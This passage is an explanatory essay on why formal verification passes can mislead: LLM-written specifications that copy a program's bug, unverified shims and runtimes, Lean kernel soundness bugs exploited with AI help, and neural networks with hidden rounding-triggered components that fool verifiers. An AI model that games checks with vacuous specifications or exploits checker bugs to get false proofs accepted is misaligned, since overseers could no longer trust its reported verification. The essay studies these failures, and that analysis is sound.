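The ratio in the last column measures how strongly a pass indicates that a program is correct. If half of all programs are correct, a pass with GPT-5.5's specification raises the chance that a program is correct from 50% to about 87%, while a pass with GPT-5.4-mini's raises it only to about 61%. If all the specifications had been faithful, a pass would have made correctness certain.

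Of the 185 passes for faulty programs, the researchers attributed 111 to specifications that copied the program's mistake and 74 to specifications too weak to expose it. They classified the passes automatically by running tests, and the results agreed only moderately with human judgement, so the split is approximate.

One of the correct programs counts the cells in a diamond shape that grows by one layer at a time, and it returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it at once. That pass confirms only that the program returns what its single line of code computes, and a wrong formula would have passed just as easily. When GPT-5.5 also saw the task, it defined the number of cells layer by layer, which was closer to the requirement, but Frama-C could not complete the proof.

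Across the correct programs, the three models obtained 341 passes when they were given only the code and 277 when they were also given the requirement. A developer who chose the method with the higher pass rate would have chosen the one that leaves out the requirement.

Models can state a program's intended behaviour correctly and still fail to get the program verified. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which concerns a verifier for programs that manage memory directly, reports that 92% of the generated preconditions and postconditions preserved the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the programs verified. Most of the errors came from the models' limited knowledge of the verifier.

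### How well the remedies work

The fastest remedy is to reject programs that lack a proper postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues' check requires at least one postcondition to mention a function or condition from a separate specification file, and it runs in less than a hundredth of a second. On their own system, it rejected about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted. However, it can reject a meaningful postcondition written directly into the program, and it accepts a condition from the specification file even if that condition is always true.

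The researchers then enforced the check while generating Rust programs for two benchmarks. On the first, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the second, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but the researchers did not rule out errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests themselves.

Another remedy is to test the specification as well as the code. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a postcondition into a program and runs it on outputs known to be wrong. If the postcondition accepts one, it is too weak. They used the tool on the specifications for their benchmark of 1,006 programming problems, which experts had also reviewed, and found 60 incomplete postconditions. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for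 both if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8.

The tool could convert 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people checked the rest. Using these tests and human review, Xie and colleagues judged 57% of GPT-5.5's specifications correct, although the same model solved 97.5% of the problems when it only had to write code.

Vempaty and colleagues applied the test to the 1,316 programs from the second Rust benchmark that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) also met the benchmark's standard for the specification. The other programs may still have been correct, but their proofs did not establish everything the task required.

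Wang, Jiang and colleagues deliberately weakened good contracts to estimate how often tests miss a weak one. The tests detected 391 of 394 changes that excluded valid inputs and 334 of 415 that weakened the postcondition. They missed a weakened postcondition when no test included an output that the original contract forbade and the weaker one allowed. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that random testing caught only two of seven errors that had already passed review by a language model.

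Proving the two implications covers every input, but it requires a trustworthy reference contract. Experts make mistakes, as they did in the verified cryptographic library libcrux. Wang, Jiang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious references from their 762 tasks for review and labelled 36 as probably defective. They repaired one by restoring a missing guarantee. Of the 11 generated contracts that had failed the comparison with the original reference, 10 then proved equivalent to the repaired one.

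Asking the model to revise its specification helps less reliably. Wang, Chen and colleagues had the models work out the requirement without seeing the code, then write a specification and revise it for up to three rounds. A language model judge could end the process even if verification had failed, since a faulty program ought to fail against a faithful specification. For correct programs, the share that passed rose from 18.5% to 24.3%. For faulty programs, the share with a faithful specification that exposed the fault rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5 did best on the faulty programs after its first revision, and its later revisions made some of the specifications less faithful.

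## Verified parts, unverified surroundings and faulty checkers

Even with a good specification and reasonable assumptions, a pass can still depend on things that nobody has proved. The running code has to match the model, the surrounding code has to behave as the proof assumes, the runtime has to work, and the checker has to accept only valid proofs. All such unproved dependencies make up the proof's trusted base.

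Researchers have found faults in every layer of the trusted base. None of the faults described below contradicted a theorem whose proof a working checker had accepted. Most lay outside what the theorem covered or broke one of its assumptions. In a few cases, nobody had run the proof, or the checker had accepted an invalid one.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point. The first two carry random numbers, from which both sides calculate a fresh session key. The third tells the phone to install the key, meaning to start encrypting with it, and the fourth confirms receipt.

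In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (2005), He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved the design of this four-way handshake secure. According to Vanhoef's summary in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, they showed that the session key stays private and that each side has confirmed the other's identity. A separate proof covers the encryption that follows. It assumes that a device never reuses a packet number with the same key, so the phone adds one to a counter before it sends each packet.

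*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to make the counter repeat. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third, and the phone then reinstalls the same key and resets its counter to zero. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message. The encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends on the key, the sender and the packet number, so two packets with the same number get the same stream. Anyone who knows the content of one can then work out the other.

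The 2005 result still holds, because the attacker never learns the session key and can't impersonate either side during a handshake. Vanhoef traces the gap to that proof's model, which did not represent when a device installs the key. The theorem about encryption also holds, because it applies only if no packet number repeats, but nobody had proved that the handshake ensures this. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), concludes that people had examined each part closely but apparently not the two together.

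Proving that devices follow the standard would not have helped. A later amendment includes a state machine for the phone's side of the handshake, in which the phone reinstalls the key whenever it receives the third message again. Windows and iOS violated the standard by ignoring the repeated message, which protected them from this attack but not from a related one on the key that all devices on a network share. A verifier that compared code with the state machine would have passed the vulnerable devices and rejected Windows and iOS.

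Android 6 and some versions of wpa_supplicant, a common Wi-Fi client for Linux, also had a fault in how they implemented the protocol. When they installed the key a second time, they installed one consisting entirely of zeros, so they stopped using the negotiated key even though it was still secret. Vanhoef suspects that the cause was a remark in the standard that suggests erasing parts of the key from memory after installing it.

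The verification company Galois argues in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the proofs exclude this behaviour by design, because every security proof covers only part of the whole. It blames summaries such as "we have proved this protocol secure" for leading readers to think a proof covers more than it does. Galois has an interest in defending the method, but the text of the theorem supports its account.

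In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first formal model that could detect the attack. The model covers the handshake, the encryption and several other mechanisms together, because they interact so closely that there is little hope of analysing them separately. Before that paper, no formal argument had shown that the patches for the attack worked.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

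A verified program also needs ordinary code to reach the network and the disk. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several servers cooperate so that the service survives if one of them crashes. These were IronFleet, whose incomplete specification came up earlier, and two others called Verdi and Chapar. The researchers found 16 bugs:

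| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that links the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | The server cut its old snapshot before it had safely saved the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated the condition it depended on, so it always held |
| Verification tools | 3 | When a user interrupted the verifier, it reported that the files had passed |
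| Protocols | 0 | |

One of the bugs in Chapar made the running system violate causal consistency, the property its developers had proved. Causal consistency requires that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. For example, if one client writes a question and another replies, no third client should see the reply without the question. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old packet could overwrite the question with the value it had replaced, and a third client would then see only the reply.

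The developers responded that causal consistency holds if the network has the properties their model assumes. That correctly states the theorem, but the system ran on a network without those properties.

Another bug occurred in code that the tools had generated from verified code. When a Verdi server falls behind, a function lists the requests the server has missed, calling itself once for each. After more than 500,000 missed requests, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. Memory is unlimited in the proof assistant's model, so the function is correct there. Verdi's proofs also covered only safety properties, which a crashed server does not violate. Of the 11 bugs in the shim layer, nine made servers crash or hang.

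The errors in the tools were potentially the worst, because they could affect every proof. IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The build program searched the verifier's output for a line giving the number of errors, found no such line, and stopped reading before the message that the prover had crashed. It then reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted "false". Adding an assertion that must fail, as engineers do to detect vacuous passes, would also have exposed this fault.

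The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence for verification, because the researchers spent more than eight months looking specifically for them. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of the 555 reports concerned the protocol. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, each of the four had at least one protocol bug that year.

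A verified protocol still leaves the rest of the system open to bugs. The 12 protocol bugs make up about 2% of the same reports, while 390 reports (70%) concerned storage and management tools. Most of those features don't exist in the verified prototypes.

Fonseca and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of errors needed for a failure. Verified code can violate its proved property only if it contains an error and the specification or the verifier contains another that hides it. Because one error is enough in the shim layer, it is a good place to concentrate testing, especially as the interface code in these systems was usually only a few hundred lines. The researchers built tests for the trusted parts alone, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

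An earlier study of compilers had a similar result. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues presented Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it to test 11 compilers by comparing how the compiled programs behaved. According to Fonseca and colleagues, Yang's team found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert. These included errors in CompCert's front end, which reads the source text and had no proof at the time. The team also found gaps in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor's assembly language, a description that is part of the model M. They found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, a stage where the other compilers had many.

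### A buffer overflow below the proof

The essay *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* cites the Csmith result to explain a more recent case. In April 2026 its author tested lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in the proof assistant Lean. One of the main theorems is that for all data below one gigabyte and every compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

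This theorem alone would hold even for two functions that return their input unchanged, although lean-zip's other proofs establish more about the compression format. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send any file.

The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent he used for the attack would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent, based on Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory fault in the library's Lean code but found two faults elsewhere.

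One bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculated the sum with 64-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came to 23. The program then tried to read up to n bytes from a file into a 23-byte space. Every version of Lean 4 had this bug, and a 156-byte archive with a false size in its header could trigger it.

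The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser requested as much memory as the archive's header specified, so a tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the stated size against the actual file.

Neither fault contradicts the theorem about compression. The theorem does not cover the parser, and it assumes that the runtime works correctly. A Lean proof is about mathematical functions and does not include the runtime's C++ code.

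Despite the number of runs, the clean result for the Lean code is better evidence for writing such a library in a memory-safe language than for the additional value of the proofs. Lean's language and type system already exclude most memory errors, so an unverified library written in Lean might have done nearly as well. The testing tools also searched mainly for crashes and memory faults, not for wrong output, so they hardly tested the theorem.

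### What was verified in libcrux

The dispute in the next case is partly about what had been verified. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in the Rust language, and uses a tool called hax to translate Rust code into F\*, a language for writing and checking proofs. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, presents thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specification or proof code.

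One of the nine caused real decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal, because code for different processors used different byte orders. Another caused the same failure as in the Wi-Fi case, but for a different reason. A 32-bit message counter in hpke-rs returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, and the encryption then reused numbers that should be used only once.

Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, had published the first of these findings on 5 February 2026. A week later Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, without naming the company. He stressed that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users must also trust the Rust compiler, hax, F\* and the system libraries. He acknowledged two of the bugs, both in unverified code, and added that "no bugs have been found in the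 verified code".

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* answered with three findings about ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen.) The first is a wrong formula. ML-KEM stores some numbers in compressed form with d bits each. To recover a number from its compressed form x, the standard multiplies x by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this with integer division, which rounds down, if it first adds half the divisor:

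⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329. For x = 0 and d = 1, the standard gives 0 and the specification gave 832. Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error when it claims that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all the values of d it lists. For d = 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.

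The second finding is also an error in the specification. ML-KEM converts polynomials into a different representation to multiply them quickly and has to convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out the conversion back in one place. The third finding is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit values, which range from 0 to 4,095, all fit into a single bit. Somebody evidently copied it from a function for 1-bit values.

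In all three cases the Rust code was correct. If F\* had fully checked that code against the wrong specification, the proof should have failed and exposed the error. But the build instructions made F\* accept the relevant modules without checking them. The lemma's module was on a list of slow modules that the build skipped by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that included them.

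These three findings therefore don't contradict Bhargavan's statement about the code, and nobody refuted a proved theorem. However, Cryspen's status page listed the lemma's module as verified for correctness, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning that F\* had not fully checked it. Bhargavan had also written that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts any proposed change, which can't have been true of modules that the build skipped. The two companies have competing commercial interests and the dispute is bitter, but anyone can check the formula and the build settings.

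The fourth error in specification or proof code that Kobeissi describes concerns ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Some of libcrux's ML-DSA code uses AVX2, a set of processor instructions that handle several numbers at once. The proofs took the behaviour of these instructions as axioms, but the specification of multiplication was wrong. A proof that relies on a wrong axiom may establish nothing about the processor, even if every step is valid.

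Bhargavan's post also describes an older library, HACL\*, which contains 245,000 lines of verified F\* code. Its users run about 135,000 lines generated from this, plus 1,800 lines of unverified supporting C code. In nine years of use, most of the reported bugs were in the supporting code, which is only about 1% of the code users run. Twice, though, verified code was wrong because it met a wrong specification, and the developers had to change the specification, the code and the proofs. These figures come from one of the library's developers, but Firefox and Linux both use the library, so outsiders have had good opportunities to find errors.

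Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of libcrypto, Amazon Web Services' cryptographic library. He sorted the weak points of both into five types and found the same types in each. The projects differed in how systematically they documented the gaps, whether they ran the proofs automatically after changes, and how clearly they told users what the proofs cover.

### Proofs about a translation

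Even if F\* checks every module, its result applies only to the translated program. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined whether hax preserves the meaning of the Rust code. The translation has 35 steps, and nobody has proved them correct. He wrote five small cryptographic programs that compile, pass ordinary functional tests and go through hax without a warning, but whose F\* versions lack something important to security.

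Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that three of the five passed F\*'s full check:

- In one, an addition can overflow. The F\* model assumes that the program stops when this happens, which is true of the version that developers test. The optimised version that users run continues with a wrong number.
- In another, the code sets a bit that should be 0 to 1, and the next line tells F\* to assume that the bit is 0. From this contradiction F\* can prove anything, so the rest of the function passes vacuously.
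- The last implements the cipher ChaCha20 correctly. But hax's library does not define what rotating the bits of a number does, so F\* would equally accept a version that rotates by 15 places instead of 16.

These examples differ in how much they count against hax. The overflow is a real mismatch between the model and the deployed program. A developer would have to write the false assumption, and other verifiers with an "assume" command have the same weakness. The wrong rotation would pass F\* but fail the cipher's published test values.

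The other two programs did not pass F\*, because of a limitation unrelated to the flaws they were meant to demonstrate. Both contain a "while" loop, and F\* could prove nothing about the loop's effect. Kobeissi notes that projects often have F\* accept modules with such loops unchecked. He also confirmed that hax handles simpler code properly. For arithmetic and loops with a fixed number of rounds, F\* checks each stated guarantee and rejects code that violates it. The five programs therefore show which flaws the tool could miss, but they are not evidence that libcrux contains the same flaws.

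### When the checker is wrong

Proof assistants are supposed to limit how much people have to trust. In Lean, a comparatively small program called the kernel checks every proof, so an error in the tools that help write a proof shouldn't matter. An error in the kernel, however, can make Lean accept a false theorem.

The Lean project's own postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, describes how Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which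 any statement follows, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report.

The bug concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values, and it is nested if one of those ways places the type inside another, as with a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel checked such a definition by replacing the inner part, "list of trees", with an auxiliary type. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the kernel never checked the part it had replaced. If the outer type did not use one of its parameters, a nonsensical argument for that parameter could go unchecked.

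For proofs that may be dishonest, the Lean project recommends a tool called comparator, which keeps the check separate from the program that produced the proof. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could be exploited even with comparator. Nanoda, an independently written checker, did not have this bug, but its developers had just fixed an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The Lean project therefore advised users who must guard against malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

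A second checker protects much better against accidents than against attacks. An honest mistake would go unnoticed only if it triggered a different bug in each checker, which is unlikely. But an attacker who knows both bugs can build a proof that exploits them together.

Rechecking a proof with the same kernel adds even less assurance. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* documents another bug, in which the kernel could treat two different expressions as equal because their short numerical codes happened to match. When the official kernel rechecked an exported copy of the affected proof, it made the same mistake. Kernels that worked out the relevant part themselves rejected the proof.

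Fonseca and colleagues had found errors only in the programs around the verifier's core, but Lean's kernel is the core of its verifier. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which describes a project to write and verify a checker for Lean in Lean itself, had already warned that an earlier proof that Lean's logic is sound did not directly apply to the current system, because that system includes nested inductive types. It recommended testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification of the checker.

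A researcher working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later found a separate kernel bug, which the project fixed on 22 July. Comparator was not vulnerable to it. According to Lean's notes for its September release (2026), adversarial testing with AI found three soundness problems in the kernel, which the developers have fixed.

Someone had to construct a malicious program to exploit the July bugs, so the bugs give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith. The risk is greater when the author is unknown or is an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept. Readers can sometimes notice that a short proof makes no sense, but the library proofs that Claude wrote are far too long for that. Those proofs used Rocq, which has a different kernel, but they depend on it just as heavily.

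## Neural networks proved over real numbers and run on computer arithmetic

Most neural network verifiers prove a theorem about a function on real numbers, but the chip that runs the network rounds nearly every result. Although the resulting error is usually tiny, the running network can still violate the proven property if the property holds only narrowly, or if somebody has designed the network to exploit the rounding.

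### How a verifier proves local robustness

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. If fᵢ(x) is the score of class i on the input x, the margin of the correct class y is its lead over the best rival:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max{fᵢ(x) : i ≠ y}

The network is locally robust around an image x₀ if

m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the formula allows all pixels to change at once, each by up to ε. It doesn't cover images in which any pixel changes by more than ε, or what a vehicle does once it acts on the answer.

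Most networks alternate between weighted sums and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. To prove the formula, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds for the whole region. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each neuron layer by layer, as in the earlier toy network. Tools such as CROWN instead bound neurons with linear formulas in the inputs, which preserve some of the relations between neurons.

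If the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. Besides splitting the input range, as on the toy network, it can split on whether a neuron's weighted sum is positive or negative. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons compute a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the margin is 1.5 − a − b. Both a and b range from 0 to 1, so the computed lower bound on the margin is −0.5 and the proof fails. Splitting on the sign of x fixes this because a and b are never both positive. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the margin is at least 0.5. The same bound holds with the roles reversed if x is negative, so the two cases together prove robustness.

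With n undecided neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so tools split only where necessary. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, instead gives each undecided neuron a yes-or-no variable and uses Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, to search for the lowest margin.

This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic. For example, if a neuron is positive throughout the region, its ReLU has no effect, and the verifier can merge two layers by multiplying their weights. The merged network is the same function over the real numbers, but on a computer it rounds at different points and can return slightly different scores. The verifier also runs on a computer, so the bounds it computes can be slightly wrong.

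### A sum that depends on its order

Single-precision floating-point numbers, the usual format for neural networks, have 24 significant binary digits. They represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but only every second one just above that. The same three numbers can therefore give two results:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the format can't represent 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216. In double precision, which has 53 significant binary digits, both lines give 1.

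A neuron may add thousands of products. Software libraries add them in different orders, and a graphics processor (GPU) adds many groups in parallel, sometimes in an order that changes from run to run. The resulting rounding errors are normally far smaller than 1. An error of 0.0000005 makes no difference if the correct class leads by 0.3, but it can change the predicted class if the lead is only 0.0000002. A pass doesn't distinguish these cases, because it establishes only that the exact margin is above zero.

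### Inputs that refuted a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained two small networks to resist perturbations, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs. They then searched regions that MIPVerify had certified as robust for images that the running network classified differently.

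They tested 32 images from each dataset with five routines for convolution, which applies the same weighted sum across an image. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample to the verifier's result.

| Convolution routine | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor (CPU), matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default routine | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
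| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the other GPU routines but rounds less accurately, and it accounts for 32 of the 82 refutations.

Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until the proven margin was close to zero, so the total is not a failure rate for ordinary images. They did not change the networks' weights. Somebody who can only choose the inputs can therefore refute a "complete" verifier's claim.

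CROWN, which is incomplete, more often ended without an answer on the same digit network, but its passes were more dependable. It proved robustness around 29 of the 32 original images and around none of the adjusted ones, because its looser bounds can't establish a property that holds so narrowly. This protection was accidental, and when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's architecture and weights, they found inputs that refuted CROWN's claims too.

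### Networks that behave differently on another machine

A verifier can allow for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity show why bounds rounded outward in this way may still not hold for the deployed network.

The short sum above illustrates their argument. A verifier that adds in the first order rounds 16,777,217 outward to the range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Its final range is 0 to 2, which contains both possible results. A verifier that adds in the second order rounds nothing and gets exactly 1, which is correct over the real numbers, but a computer that adds in the first order returns 0. Szász and his co-authors prove that outward-rounded bounds always contain the exact result, and that they also contain the computed result if the computer adds in the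 same order as the verifier. If the computer uses a different order, the bounds may not contain its result.

They then built five networks, each with a hidden component that reacts to the machine's arithmetic. All five were versions of a digit classifier that normally gets 98.11% of test images right, and the active component reduced this to 0.11%. Two networks reacted to precision and three to the order of addition. The researchers ran these three in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). With PyTorch on a GPU, one network scored 0.11% when it processed images singly and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

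Szász and his co-authors tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations and the others in one each, for ten configurations in all. They ran each configuration on 100 test images and counted it as failing if it certified the network as robust around any of them.

| What the network reacts to | Where it misbehaved | Configurations that failed |
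|---|---|---|
| Precision | At the precision its designers had chosen | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder to detect | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest to detect | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

That makes 26 failures in 40 tests. The ten in the last row are open to objection because nobody saw that network misbehave. Without that row, 16 of 30 tests failed. Szász and his co-authors reply that a verifier should cover every order of addition a complex machine might use, since nobody can list them all. They also attribute the four successes on the "harder" network to luck, since the tools happened to have wide enough ranges or a different order of addition.

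For the two harder order-sensitive networks, the certificates were true of the real-valued function, which behaves normally, but did not hold for every machine that might run it. An older test network, designed to exploit rounding inside the verifier itself, misled three of the eight configurations that could process it, all of which rely on numerical optimisation.

These attacks require control over the network's weights, so they give little reason to expect such behaviour in a network its owner trained honestly. They matter much more to someone who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because it passed a verifier.

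### Checking the network as a C program

Verifying the program that will run would include its arithmetic in the model M. The standard exchange files for neural networks leave out too many details for this. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote the networks as C programs and tested eight general software verifiers, including ESBMC, on 912 tasks with known answers.

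One of their examples is the function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|). A proof over the real numbers can establish that it never decreases as x grows. In single precision, the C function returns 0.9375 for the input 15 but 0.9374999 for the slightly larger input 15.0000029, so it violates the theorem even though the theorem is true. A software verifier can represent the rounding and find the violation.

The more faithful model severely limits the scale of verification. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. On average, they gave the correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong verdict on 3% and no verdict on the rest, so about one in five definite verdicts was wrong. Wrong verdicts can be false alarms or false passes, and both make a tool hard to rely on. With tools this unreliable, the more faithful model did not produce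 more trustworthy passes.

The C programs also do not fully specify the arithmetic. Many networks use functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose exact results depend on the mathematical library. Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, but it hardly improved the verdicts. They used the tools' settings from a 2024 competition, and the tools may have improved since. Most of them improved sharply within a year after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared.

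### Planted counterexamples

An ordinary programming error in a verifier can also cause it to pass a faulty network. Such errors are hard to notice on difficult problems, where one tool may report a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 neural network verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a set about vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

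In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted counterexamples in 26 small networks by training them to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying other inputs nearby correctly. They kept the 206 counterexamples that strong automated searches had failed to find. A verifier that claims a network is robust in a region containing one of these counterexamples must be wrong.

Three tools made such claims:

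- α,β-CROWN passed 10 of the 20 faulty cases in networks with average pooling, or 7 with a different splitting method.
- NeuralSAT passed 10 of the same 20 cases, or 4 with a different splitting method.
- Marabou's 2023 version passed 10 of the 18 cases in networks that use tanh and 19 of the 20 in vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its average, and the library assumed that the blocks always lie exactly side by side. When they didn't, it computed wrong bounds without a warning. Agreement between the two tools would therefore have been poor evidence, just as FDR4 and Isabelle could share a translation error in FORGE. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in the connection to Gurobi, but nobody has established the cause.

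PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou passed none of the faulty cases they could process, although neither supported the vision transformers. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT verified 25% of the ordinary cases, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN, so it had fewer opportunities to make a false claim.

The competition now includes a set of problems based on this work. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's set had a counterexample, so a verdict of "holds" probably resulted from a bug.

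### Size and errors in the 2026 competition

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 800 times as many as the largest C program in Manino and colleagues' benchmark. But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. On a set of much smaller image classifiers trained for robustness, the best tool settled 38 of 60 problems. Three tools settled all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a group of networks for aircraft collision avoidance with about 13,000 parameters each.

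Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 incorrect results in the main track. Not all of these are false proofs, because the list includes cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid input. The tool Agate produced 955 of the incorrect results, and its developer describes a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT produced 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced one. Vibecheck, which came second, produced none, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

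Another entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs it finds. It can answer "holds" when this search finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound, so they do not count as passes.

When the organisers run a network to settle a dispute between two verifiers, they use floating point. The rules therefore penalise a proof that is correct over the real numbers if rounding alone causes a violation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that very close cases depend on numerical details, and they fixed the software versions and hardware so that the verdict is at least repeatable.

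### What quantisation does to a proof

Engineers often quantise a network before deployment, storing its numbers with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 32. This saves memory and time, but it changes the weights far more than ordinary rounding does.

Suppose two inputs both equal 1. Their weights are 0.34 and 0.34 for class A and 0.26 and 0.36 for class B, so A scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. If the quantised format allows only multiples of 0.1, A's weights both round to 0.3 and B's round to 0.3 and 0.4, so B scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6.

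A robustness proof for the original network also applies to the quantised one if the margin between the correct class's score and the highest other score is large enough. Suppose quantisation changes each score by at most δ everywhere in the region. The correct class's score can then fall by δ while the highest other score rises by δ, so the margin shrinks by at most 2δ. If the verifier has proved that the original margin is greater than 2δ throughout the region, the quantised network is robust there too. This argument also requires a proof that the bound δ holds across the whole region, which comparing the two networks on a sample of images doesn't provide.

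Without such a bound, the original pass establishes nothing about the quantised network, which could be more or less robust. The direct solution is to verify the quantised network itself. The verifier must also model the arithmetic the network runs on, since a proof that uses the rounded weights but assumes real arithmetic still leaves out rounding during the computation.

### Remedies and their limits

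**Outward rounding** keeps the theorem about real numbers valid. The guarantee also covers a deployed network if the verifier is given the precision, the rounding rule and a fixed order of operations. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on a CPU. Szász and his co-authors know of no sound verifier for machines that vary the order, and they suspect that finding the worst order is computationally intractable in general.

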